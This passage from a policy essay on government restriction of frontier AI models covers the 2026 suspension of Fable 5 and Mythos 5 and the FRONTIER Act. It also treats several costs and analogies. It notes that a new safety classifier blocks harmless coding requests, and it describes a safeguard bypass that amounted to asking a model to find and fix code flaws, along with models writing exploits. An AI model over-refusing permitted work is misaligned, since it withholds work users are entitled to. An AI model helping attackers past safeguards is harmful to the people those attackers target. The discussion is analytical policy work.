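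Mythos-class models were dangerous enough to justify some caution. AISI had found that Mythos Preview could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. Giving 70 more companies access would have created more accounts for criminals to steal and more employees who might misuse their access, but it would also have meant more people repairing flaws. Officials could reasonably have opposed the expansion on security grounds alone.

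They also had a reasonable case for checking GPT-5.6. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, OpenAI found the model's strongest version competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. It also identified flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, but did not combine them into a complete attack without help. These results, which are OpenAI's own, suggest that the model was about as worrying as Mythos Preview, whose spread the White House had already opposed.

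Danger is a weaker explanation for the directive against Fable 5. Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests with older and less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the same exploit. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 could have gotten the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic also says that CAISI, part of the department that issued the directive, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

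Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. The Amazon technique might score high for ease, because Anthropic says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. But if weaker models give the same answers, an attacker gains almost nothing from it.

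The officials did not have all these results on 12 June. They knew that somebody had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and that those safeguards restricted the use of a model as capable as Mythos 5. A narrow bypass can lead to a wider one, and an attack on a hospital, unlike a suspension, can't be reversed. This is a good argument for a short suspension while experts compare the models.

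The bypass is a weaker argument for keeping the models offline for nineteen days, or for an order against foreigners, since an American criminal could have used it too. It also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected users. Officials may have had another reason. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the bureau lifted the controls after revising its view of "diversion risk", the chance that a product will reach someone who should not have it. The government has not disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether the original assessment was sound.

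### Whether the quarrel with Anthropic mattered

The directive came less than four months after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and many critics saw a connection. OpenAI's treatment offers a rough comparison, because it had no similar dispute with the administration and had reportedly supported the May order.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Mandatory directive | Request |
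| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Users at the start of the restriction | None | About 20 approved companies |
| Time until broad access | 19 days (Fable 5) | 12 days until approval |

The quarrel with Anthropic cannot be the only explanation, because officials also restricted a model from OpenAI, a friendlier company. But they were gentler with OpenAI, as one would expect if the quarrel made them harsher towards Anthropic.

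The difference also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had not yet released its model, so officials could ask it to wait. Fable 5 was already public, and it is much harder for a company to agree to withdraw a popular product. The anonymous official claimed that the government turned to export controls only after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The administration was also divided about Anthropic. The White House had called its April meeting with Amodei productive, and the Commerce Department had an agreement to test Anthropic's models even while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

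A fair test for retaliation would need another company's model that was already on sale and had a similar bypass. If officials had quietly asked that company to fix the fault, the evidence of retaliation would be strong. No such case is known, so the public record can't yet show how much the quarrel mattered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", a criticism that does not depend on motive. Without written rules, even officials with no grudge would have had difficulty treating two companies alike.

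### Blame, advantage and secrecy

Fear of blame may explain why the June directive came so quickly. Officials had seen the Amazon report, and if they had done nothing and someone had later used Fable 5 in an attack, reporters would have asked why. The government had also helped test the model's safeguards before the launch, so it shared responsibility for any failure.

The usual asymmetry was weaker here than in a benefits office, however, because the people who lost access noticed at once. Anthropic claimed that it was withdrawing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a hundred security experts complained in public. Trump had already shown in May that he worried about being blamed for holding AI back. The review period fell from about 90 days in the draft order to 30 in the signed one, so officials do respond to the harm from delay when powerful people point it out. A rural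 hospital waiting for a better security tool has no comparable access to the president.

The wish for exclusive use fits the April objection best, since officials reportedly worried that new customers would leave less computing power for the government. But they may have wanted only enough computing power for the government, not to exclude other users. An agency that wanted exclusive use would still have objected after Anthropic bought more chips, and nobody outside the negotiations knows whether officials would have. The explanation fits the June directive poorly, because the directive led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 for all its customers, not only the foreign ones, although officials may not have foreseen this.

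Secrecy probably did not cause the first restrictions, but it makes all of them harder to judge. Danger explains the secrecy less well than it explains the rest of the policy, since large developers have already read the framework that small ones can't see. Officials may find unpublished rules easier to change, or they may want to avoid a public argument about whether the policy amounts to licensing, and the known facts fit either motive.

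### Effects on users, foreign staff, allies and smaller developers

Ordinary users lost Fable 5 for nineteen days, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. When it returned, it was somewhat less useful to programmers because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. OpenAI's customers had to wait at least twelve days for GPT-5.6 unless they worked for one of the approved companies.

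The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so an engineer from Canada or India could not lawfully use the model she had helped build. The company may therefore have had fewer people to repair the fault that worried the government. Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign users of AI. Lutnick's letter removed the restriction on foreign employees along with the others, but a company that hires abroad now has to consider that the government could reimpose it within hours.

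The directive, as Anthropic described it, did not exempt allied countries. This was especially awkward for Britain, because AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Access then returned in stages, starting with Americans. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international Glasswing partners, so defenders abroad waited longer for a tool that some American defenders already had. Conner points out that, without the text of the framework, nobody can tell whether it prevents developers from sharing later models with foreign governments. If it does, an ally that wants to test a new American model before its own hospitals and banks start using it would have to ask the American government.

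Smaller developers now have to plan around rules most of them have not read, although they did not lose a product. A start-up can't tell an investor whether its next model will need a review, how long the review might take, or whether its first customers will need government approval. It may also struggle to match what the large companies did to satisfy officials. Anthropic promised dedicated staff, computing power for government researchers and round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. If officials come to expect such efforts from everyone, a company with 30 employees could find a voluntary review harder to satisfy than a published licensing rule with a fixed fee and a deadline.

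## How to weigh what confinement costs

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its users noticed at once. Most losses from confinement are less noticeable, so an agency has to look for them before it can compare them with the danger. They include work that people don't do, defences that nobody repairs, errors that outsiders would have found, and displaced use, in which people turn to unapproved or foreign tools because the approved one is unavailable or too limited.

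### Measuring each cost

An agency can measure how much work goes undone without a tool by giving it to some offices before others. If a benefits agency gave a drafting tool to ten randomly chosen offices in January and to ten more in July, it could compare how many letters each group answered between those months and how many of the replies contained mistakes. The comparison would miss slower effects. Vaintrob argues that experience with AI accumulates, so early users find later tools easier to adopt. She also worries that a government without AI expertise will struggle to oversee the companies that sell AI.

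The simplest measure for defences is how much longer people remain exposed. Suppose a restriction delays a repair by 30 days at 1,000 hospitals, and each unrepaired hospital has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in each day. The delay would lead to an expected 1,000 × 30 × 0.0001 = 3 extra break-ins. Officials could get the number of hospitals and days from software records, but they would have to estimate the daily chance from past attacks.

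Errors that outsiders would have found are harder to count, because nobody has found them yet. They can be estimated with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. An internal team and an outside team test the same model separately. If the internal team finds 40 faults, the outside team finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, then the internal team has found two-thirds of the faults the outside team found. If it has also found two-thirds of all the faults, the model has about 60, and a secret test by the internal team alone would have missed 20. The true total is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy faults.

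Agencies can use anonymous surveys and network records to estimate how often staff use outside AI tools instead of the confined system, but they have to avoid counting a loss twice. When a clerk drafts letters with ChatGPT on her own phone, the work still gets done, so it shouldn't be counted as lost output. Her agency does lose control over what she types, and it may have no record of how she reached a decision.

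### Public employees and unapproved tools

*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27 percent of government professionals told the information company Thomson Reuters they used AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34 percent of professionals in all fields. Butler attributes the practice largely to slow purchasing and approval. But companies can usually buy software faster than governments, so slow approval is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may also prefer the tools they use at home, or not know which tools their employer allows.

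KPMG (2025) found that 22 percent of Canadian public sector organisations had adopted AI, and that half of the public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools. Some employers may permit this, so the share that counts as displaced use is probably less than half.

The highest figures come from Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. In workplaces that scored low on "enablement", meaning access to approved tools and support, 64 percent of enthusiastic AI users logged in with personal accounts, and 70 percent used AI for work without their manager knowing. These percentages describe only that group, not public servants in general. Comparing workplaces by enablement is also partly circular, because the score itself depends on whether staff use workplace tools or personal ones.

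In the same survey's low-scoring workplaces, a third of the people who used AI in their private lives never used it at work. Without an approved tool, some employees therefore seem to turn to unapproved ones, while others use none at work.

Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the Public First survey. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to professionals, and KPMG advises organisations on adopting AI, so all three companies benefit if governments worry about unapproved use. Their figures also don't show how many people would switch to an approved tool if they had one, which an agency needs to know before blaming its restrictions for unapproved use. However, the number of staff who could turn to unapproved tools is growing. Smart Cities Dive reported Gallup findings that 43 percent of American public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17 percent in mid-2023,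 and that only 37 percent said their organisation had a clear AI strategy.

### The acting cyber chief and ChatGPT

On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to ThreatBeat, which reproduced part of the article, he had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after joining the agency in May, when the Department of Homeland Security blocked it for its other employees. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off security alerts and a departmental review.

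Both accounts rely on the four anonymous officials who spoke to Politico, so they don't independently confirm the uploads. CISA did say Gottumukkala had permission to use the public version, and called the arrangement "short-term and limited". In February, Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to ask whether the report was accurate, why he had wanted the public version, which documents he had uploaded, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove them.

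If the report is right, Gottumukkala used the tool openly, under an exception to a ban. Whether that counts as displaced use depends on whether an approved tool would have met his needs. The exception exposed the department to the kind of leak that a ban is supposed to prevent, while most of its staff got no benefit from ChatGPT. The case also suggests why agencies undercount displaced use. The department's systems flagged his use, but they could not have detected an employee typing the same text into a personal phone.

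### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone after faking a laboratory's letterhead, and no law forbade him to have them. Stephen Morse, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes what followed in *Pathogen Security* (2015). He helped design the first rules, which from 1997 required laboratories to register before they sent or received certain dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to several targets, and five people died. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, but the register covered only those that had transferred it since 1997. New laws in 2001 and 2002 also regulated possession, requiring background checks, inspections and detailed records.

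Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure what these laws did to research. They counted American papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, and compared them with the research money awarded. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. Morse gives the results:

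| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The control shows that research was becoming more expensive even without the rules. Adjusted for that rise, the cost per paper grew nearly fourfold for anthrax and about one and a half times for Ebola.

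The rules may not have caused all of the remaining increase. Funding for research on select agents grew rapidly after the attacks, and a laboratory that spends a grant on a new building may publish nothing from that grant for years. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research being done, or for the rising price of animals and experiments in high-security laboratories.

Interviews support the view that the rules did some of the damage. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, who said it took her about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to get into the next level down, where training begins. Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, said some researchers thought the paperwork doubled the time their work took.

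The field still grew after 2002. Dias and colleagues found more papers and more new authors, though authors left sooner than those who worked on the control. So the rules did not stop the research, but each dollar seems to have bought less of it.

The benefit of these rules is harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. That is reassuring, but we can't tell from it how many thefts the rules prevented. Someone with microbiological training can also isolate many select agents from nature. Even so, 93.4 percent of the investigators in one survey, who had to work under the rules, thought the government should regulate these agents. Many critics objected instead to applying the same controls to every agent on the list. In 2010 President Obama ordered a separate tier for the most dangerous agents, and officials put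 13 in it.

This case is a poor guide to AI in two ways. About 13,000 people had approval to handle select agents at the end of 2012, whereas restricting a popular AI model can affect millions of people who have nothing to do with security. Anthrax also stays dangerous for decades, so slow clearance delays the research but doesn't make the protection pointless. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, so a defender who waited nine months for clearance to use a restricted model might get it after criminals had downloaded an equally capable one.

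### Satellites under arms-export rules

For most of the time between 1976 and 2014, the United States controlled exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It moved them to looser Commerce Department rules in 1996, but Congress reversed the change after two American manufacturers allegedly helped a Chinese company investigate failed rocket launches, and ITAR applied again from 1999.

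The American share of the market then fell, though estimates of the fall vary widely. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory put the share at 63 percent in 1996–98 and 41 percent in 2002–05. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports that the American share fell from 83 to 50 percent, and that the French firm Alcatel doubled its share to over 20 percent between 1998 and 2004. American firms complained that foreign governments set deadlines too short for anyone who needed an American licence. After the change, according to The Space Review, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to the American rules.

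Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, disputes that the rules caused most of the decline, noting that the American share reached 69 percent in 2013, while ITAR still applied. The industry also records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports a study that attributed most of a 30-point fall in 2000 to the export controls. If the study counted revenue in the usual way, most of those satellites were ordered before the rules changed. The collapse of the dot-com boom also bankrupted several American satellite companies, and Europe and China had their own reasons to build satellite industries.

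Alcatel advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no American parts. But Hoffner reports that the most profitable model contained American components whose makers had failed to get licences, and that its manufacturer had abandoned the line by 2013.

Hoffner's point about launch dates rules out much of the early evidence, but it applies less to the figures for 2002–05, because many of the satellites launched then were ordered after the change. The share had recovered by 2013, but it might have been higher still without the rules. In the 2007 study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to licensing problems over 2003–06, or about $600 million a year. An aerospace trade association estimated a loss of $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year, and published the figure to coincide with a congressional hearing on reform (SpacePolicyOnline,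 *AIA*). The estimates cover different things, but both come from companies that wanted looser rules. The restriction probably reduced the industry's sales, particularly in China, without ending its lead.

AI customers could change suppliers much faster than satellite buyers. An airline that dislikes its satellite has to wait years for another, but a software company can often change AI models within days, so even a restriction of a few weeks could send customers to a foreign supplier. They could also return just as quickly. AI users can download free alternatives, which satellite buyers never could. The history of satellites is therefore better evidence that buyers look for unrestricted suppliers than of how many AI customers would leave.

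### The degraded GPS signal

Until May 2000, the American military kept the best GPS signal for itself and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate under a policy called Selective Availability. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) estimated that a basic civilian receiver was accurate to about 100 metres, and would be accurate to about 30 metres without this reduction.

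The loss of accuracy also weakened a safety check in which aircraft receivers compare signals from several satellites to detect a faulty one. Analysts estimated that with 21 satellites working, the check would be available 81 percent of the time during one type of landing approach, compared with 91 percent without the loss of accuracy.

As with encryption in the 1990s, people found ways around the restriction. Ambulance services and other users bought receivers that used a second signal to correct the error. These cost several hundred dollars more than basic receivers, and some users also paid subscription fees. The Coast Guard built a network of radio beacons for the same purpose, according to Ocean Navigator (2000). One part of the government was spending money to remove errors that another part had added. Anyone who could receive the corrections, friendly or not, could avoid much of the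 restriction.

When President Clinton ended the policy, the White House explained that the military could now degrade the signal in a single region without affecting users elsewhere. It claimed that receivers would become ten times more accurate, while the government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* more cautiously predicted an improvement from 100 metres to 20. Because the same satellites and receivers were in use before and after the change, its effect on accuracy is much easier to isolate than the effects of the pathogen or satellite rules.

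No American official could run such a clean test on AI. The government owned the satellites and could change the signal for everybody at once, whereas companies own the frontier models. The military could also replace a worldwide restriction with a regional one by jamming radio signals over a battlefield, but jamming wouldn't stop an open-weight model running on a laptop there. An AI model's usefulness is also harder to measure than a satellite signal's accuracy, which is a single number in metres, because a model can be excellent at repairing software and useless at summarising a medical file.

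### Comparing three options

An official still has to decide before good measurements exist. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the costs fit together. She adds up what a system would contribute, then subtracts the expected harm from its use and the harm from people who turn to other tools:

value = usefulness − expected harm − displaced use

She has three options. She can open the system to everyone, give different users different levels of access, or seal it on an isolated network:

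- Open: 100 − 60 − 0 = 40
- Graded: 80 − 20 − 5 = 55
- Sealed: 30 − 2 − 20 = 8

Graded access is the best option because it avoids two-thirds of the harm and loses only a fifth of the usefulness. Sealing the system avoids nearly all the harm, but it removes most of the usefulness and leads many people to use unapproved tools.

Now suppose the harm is five times greater. The open system is worth 100 − 300 = −200, the graded one 80 − 100 − 5 = −25, and the sealed one 30 − 10 − 20 = 0. The sealed system now has the highest value, although its usefulness hasn't changed.

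| Harm compared with the first estimate | Open | Graded | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | **70** | 65 | 9 |
| The same | 40 | **55** | 8 |
| Three times | −80 | **15** | 4 |
| Five times | −200 | −25 | **0** |

If she multiplies her first guess of the harm by *k*, open access is worth 100 − 60*k*, graded access 75 − 20*k* and sealing 10 − 2*k*. Open access is best when *k* is below about 0.6, sealing is best when it is above about 3.6, and graded access is best in between, so she doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm. She does need to know whether the harm is closer to her first guess or to five times that, which may be hard to judge for a new model with hacking skills.

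The sealed system's higher score also depends on the harm from displaced use staying at 20. That is reasonable if the main danger is that staff will paste documents into a public chatbot, since the harm from a leaked document doesn't depend on how well the agency's own model can hack. But if people turn to a foreign model with the same dangerous abilities, the harm from displaced use rises fivefold too. The graded option is then worth 80 − 100 − 25 = −45 and the sealed one 30 − 10 − 100 = −80, so graded access is less bad. Rejecting the system altogether would still leave the value below zero, because people would still use the foreign model.

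The ranking therefore depends on how bad the harm is and whether confinement would prevent it. Two officials who agree about a system's usefulness can reasonably reach opposite decisions if they disagree about either of these.

### Why the benefit side stays blank

An official making this comparison will usually find much more information about harm than about usefulness. The assessors who prepare her file for an authorization to operate list the system's weaknesses but not the work it would save.

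Investigations collect the same kind of information. Grassley asked Gottumukkala eight questions, nearly all about what he had uploaded and who had allowed it. Grassley did not ask how much work the department lost by blocking ChatGPT for everyone else, which was sensible in a letter about a possible leak.

Estimating a benefit is also harder than listing risks. An agency can test a system for security flaws before anyone uses it, but it can't learn how much time the system saves until some staff have tried it, and they can't try it until it's approved. Much of the benefit may go to people outside the agency. For example, a shorter wait for a pension doesn't appear in the budget of the security office that approved the software.

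An official who fears blame has another reason not to ask for an estimate of how much work a system would save. If she refuses the system and her file contains an estimate of 40,000 hours, a reporter can use it against her.

In the pathogen, satellite and GPS cases, most of the figures on lost benefits came from people outside the offices that ran the restrictions. University researchers studied the pathogen rules eight years after Congress tightened them. After years of industry complaints, the Air Force and the Commerce Department surveyed satellite makers about rules that the State Department administered. Agency staff who want a better chatbot, and the claimants it would help, are less organised than satellite makers.

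The team that wants an AI system could estimate its benefits, but it has an incentive to exaggerate them. An official who knows this will discount a claim that the system saves each employee five hours a week, but she may have no evidence for a better number. She then has to weigh several hundred pages of documented risks against an estimate she doesn't trust.

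## Confinement, integration and the rules between them

An official who has good figures for a system's risks but poor ones for its benefits will probably rely on a general view of AI policy. Writers on the subject offer several such views, which differ mainly on how long anyone can keep a model's abilities from others and whom to trust with the decision.

### Security first

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes a secured national project because he believes that AI able to do AI research is only a few years away, and that the first country to get it will gain a decisive military advantage. If he is right, the theft of one model could do more harm than years of lost usefulness.

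*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes confinement mainly as a defense against terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips and guard model weights much as they guard enriched uranium. To keep any state from dominating the others, the paper relies instead on the threat of sabotage, and it calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction".

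Uranium stays scarce, however, while a model's abilities get cheaper to reproduce every year, and Chinese companies publish the weights of capable models. Supporters can reply that chips still limit who can train the newest models, though not who can run published ones. The threat of sabotage also depends on each state seeing what the others are doing, and a better training method can't be seen from space as easily as a new data centre.

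### Wide use and stronger defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They would put most defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can check who sent it. They also think keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

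Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about slow change also counts against them, because hospitals adapt more slowly than ransomware gangs. They could reply that a restriction only postpones the problem and may keep good tools from the hospitals' own technicians.

They are probably right about hacking in the long run, but may be wrong over a few months. Their approach is also harder to apply to biological weapons, because nobody can install an update against a new pathogen.

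### Time for defences to catch up

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a position between these two. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that lasting restrictions would have to become increasingly intrusive as training gets cheaper. But there is a delay between when a company first demonstrates an ability and when nearly anyone can afford it. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences. On this view, a restriction is worth having only if it lengthens the delay and people use the extra time.

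An invented example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose 5,000 hospitals need a repair, and each month 15 percent of those still exposed install it. If criminals get an equally good model after five months, about 2,200 hospitals are still exposed. A restriction that delays the criminals by two more months reduces that to about 1,600. If the government instead pays for technicians who raise the monthly rate to 25 percent, only about 1,200 are exposed after the original five months. In this example, faster repairs help more than the restriction, and doing both would help most.

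Toner's approach has a political weakness. An official who restricts a model can show that she acted, but one who pays for technicians gets little credit for the attacks they prevent. A government may therefore restrict the model and neglect the repairs.

### A state that understands AI

Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, wants the government to adopt AI sooner so that it can keep up with the companies it oversees. She imagines export-control staff using AI to check compliance automatically, financial regulators scanning for market manipulation, and NIST testing new models quickly. She favours looking for measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring engineers and letting one agency reuse another's authorization. She rejects the general question of whether to speed up or slow down adoption, because no single mechanism controls it across the government.

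Vaintrob concedes several risks. Whoever controls a government's AI systems may be able to bias them or access sensitive data, reliance on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it, and rival countries might speed up their own adoption in response. She thinks careful preparation can reduce these risks but not eliminate them. She warns that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most, so she prefers a few strong ones. She wants teams of AI experts ready to join the government at short notice in case it adopts AI late and in a rush.

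Her argument is stronger for some kinds of adoption than others. More than a million people drafting memos on GenAI.mil will learn something about chatbots, but that won't help the Pentagon judge whether a new model can take over a network. The Pentagon needs engineers who test models to do that, and a few hundred of them would perhaps do more for oversight than a million new users.

### Preparing to regulate

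In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without imposing much regulation yet. They think transformative AI could plausibly arrive within about ten years and will probably do more good than harm, but they believe nobody knows how best to govern it. Because capable institutions take years to build, a government that waits for certainty may not have them when it needs them. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, tests before deployment, information-sharing with allies, and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly.

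They claim that these measures would burden companies very little and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That seems right for whistleblower protection and for hiring government experts, but more doubtful for mandatory testing, which could be a serious expense for a small start-up. They also claim that the stakes justify governments taking almost any measure that slightly improves the odds. This goes too far, because officials rarely know in advance which measures will improve the odds, and supporters of a sealed national project could make the same argument.

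Leicht expects that once the NSA sees models first and has weeks to consider them, its officials will "realise they could act", which is a reason to doubt that they would only prepare. A defender of Winter and Bullock could reply that one office should test models and a different one, under a stricter procedure, should decide whether to restrict them.

### Divided authority

Leicht proposes dividing authority before the security agencies acquire all of it. He wants stronger outside evaluators, a continuing role for civilian agencies, and a law from Congress soon. He also favours an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. If such a body could establish what happened in an AI incident, the intelligence agencies would not be the only ones to know.

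Leicht thinks people who fear AI and people who want to accelerate it could both support dividing authority over it. The first group would keep outside checks on safety, and the second would keep a single cautious agency from controlling every release. But divided authority can slow decisions, especially if every participant has a veto, and Congress may write a worse statute if it hurries. Leicht accepts the risk of a worse statute because he expects the executive to gather more power during any delay. He notes that Congress often hands power to the executive when it legislates after a shock, as it did with the PATRIOT Act after the September 2001 attacks.

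### Thresholds and deadlines

Any of these positions would need rules that work even when officials fear blame, classify out of habit, and sometimes want a capability for their own agency. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains several such rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

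A published threshold works against secrecy, for the reasons De Mooy gives. The bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later modifications. An agency could defeat the rule by keeping a second, classified threshold and relying on that one instead. The June executive order already provides for such a threshold.

The bill's threshold also has a technical weakness, because officials may raise it but not lower it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the bill would no longer cover a new model with the same dangerous ability. Letting officials lower the threshold would fix this, but it would also let an agency that wanted more control regulate much smaller companies.

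If a model is released by default after a deadline, an official can no longer hold it up just by not answering. She has to object in writing before the time runs out. This makes delay easier to trace to her, but it doesn't reduce the blame she would face if the model proved harmful, so she may object at the last minute to be safe.

She may also approve in a hurry. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines later had more safety problems than medicines it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but the finding is still a reason to pair any deadline with enough staff to meet it.

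The easiest way for an agency to get around a deadline is to delay its start by declaring the company's submission incomplete. It can also ask for an extension that the company is afraid to refuse. Leicht expects officials to drag out their tests and call back on Monday instead of Friday. Congress could count the time from when testers first get access to the model and forbid extensions by consent, although the ban would also block extensions that both sides wanted.

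### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and would expire after 45 days at most.

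The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days.

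Written reasons weaken the habit of secrecy, and the burden of proof makes it riskier for an official to restrict a model only to protect herself. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except in constitutional challenges, so a model could be off the market for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence.

The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days. Under the bill, Anthropic's quickest remedy would have been to ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have had to answer within 14 days. If the company had applied on 12 June, the answer would have been due on 26 June, the day the government restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. So the bill might not have ended the suspension sooner, but it would have required officials to explain it.

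The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's best evidence, that other models could write the same exploit, helps the company. The definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its explicit exception for public information doesn't apply to information that people can get only from another foundation model, a broad category that includes chatbots such as Kimi.

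The act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop officials from openly using export controls for that purpose. An agency could avoid the clause by citing a lesser danger it doesn't cover, such as ordinary misuse or diversion abroad. Officials would then face less procedure for restricting a model they called mildly dangerous than for one they called catastrophic. An informal request could also escape review if the company complied and never sued.

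The government could also use classification to get around the hearing. If the NSA gave the Commerce Secretary only a conclusion and kept its evidence, the Secretary could hand over "all information" relied on without revealing much. A hearing officer with a clearance could demand the underlying tests, but the bill doesn't require the officer to have a clearance.

If a restriction has an expiry date, an official must act to renew it, so officials' reluctance to sign things favors letting it end. One provisional order and one final order would last up to 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is close to the lower end of AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking, so a restriction that wasn't renewed would end roughly when it stopped being useful.

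Renewal can become routine, however. A national emergency in the United States lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents renewed the one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year through 2025. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring a fresh finding, and it bars a second provisional order on the same facts. But it does not limit the number of renewals, and an official could write much the same finding each time.

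### An official for lost benefits

An agency could make a named official accountable for the benefits it loses by refusing AI systems. She would estimate each system's benefit before the decision and publish the estimate afterwards. If the agency refused the system, she would report a year later on the work that went undone. In the threshold model, this adds blame for lost benefits. Too much of that blame would lead to reckless approvals, so someone else should accept the security risk. A superior could decide after hearing from both.

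The agency could defeat this by appointing a junior employee with no access to the system's users or data, or by classifying her estimates. The agency would find it harder to ignore an official who reported to its head and whose estimates an inspector checked against results. Even then, her early estimates would probably be poor.

A board that weighs use against restriction can also reduce an agency's wish to keep a capability for itself, because the agency no longer decides alone. The government's board for software flaws is a precedent, but security agencies are strongly represented on it, and an AI board with the same membership could approve what those agencies already wanted. Giving the health and banking departments seats would help, as would publishing how many restrictions the board approved.

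The voting rule matters as much as the membership. If five members each have an 80 percent chance of approving a good system and decide independently, the board will approve it 33 percent of the time when the vote must be unanimous and 94 percent of the time when a majority is enough. The gap would be smaller on real boards because members influence each other. Sharing responsibility is also risky because each member can blame the others for a bad decision.

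### Independent evaluators

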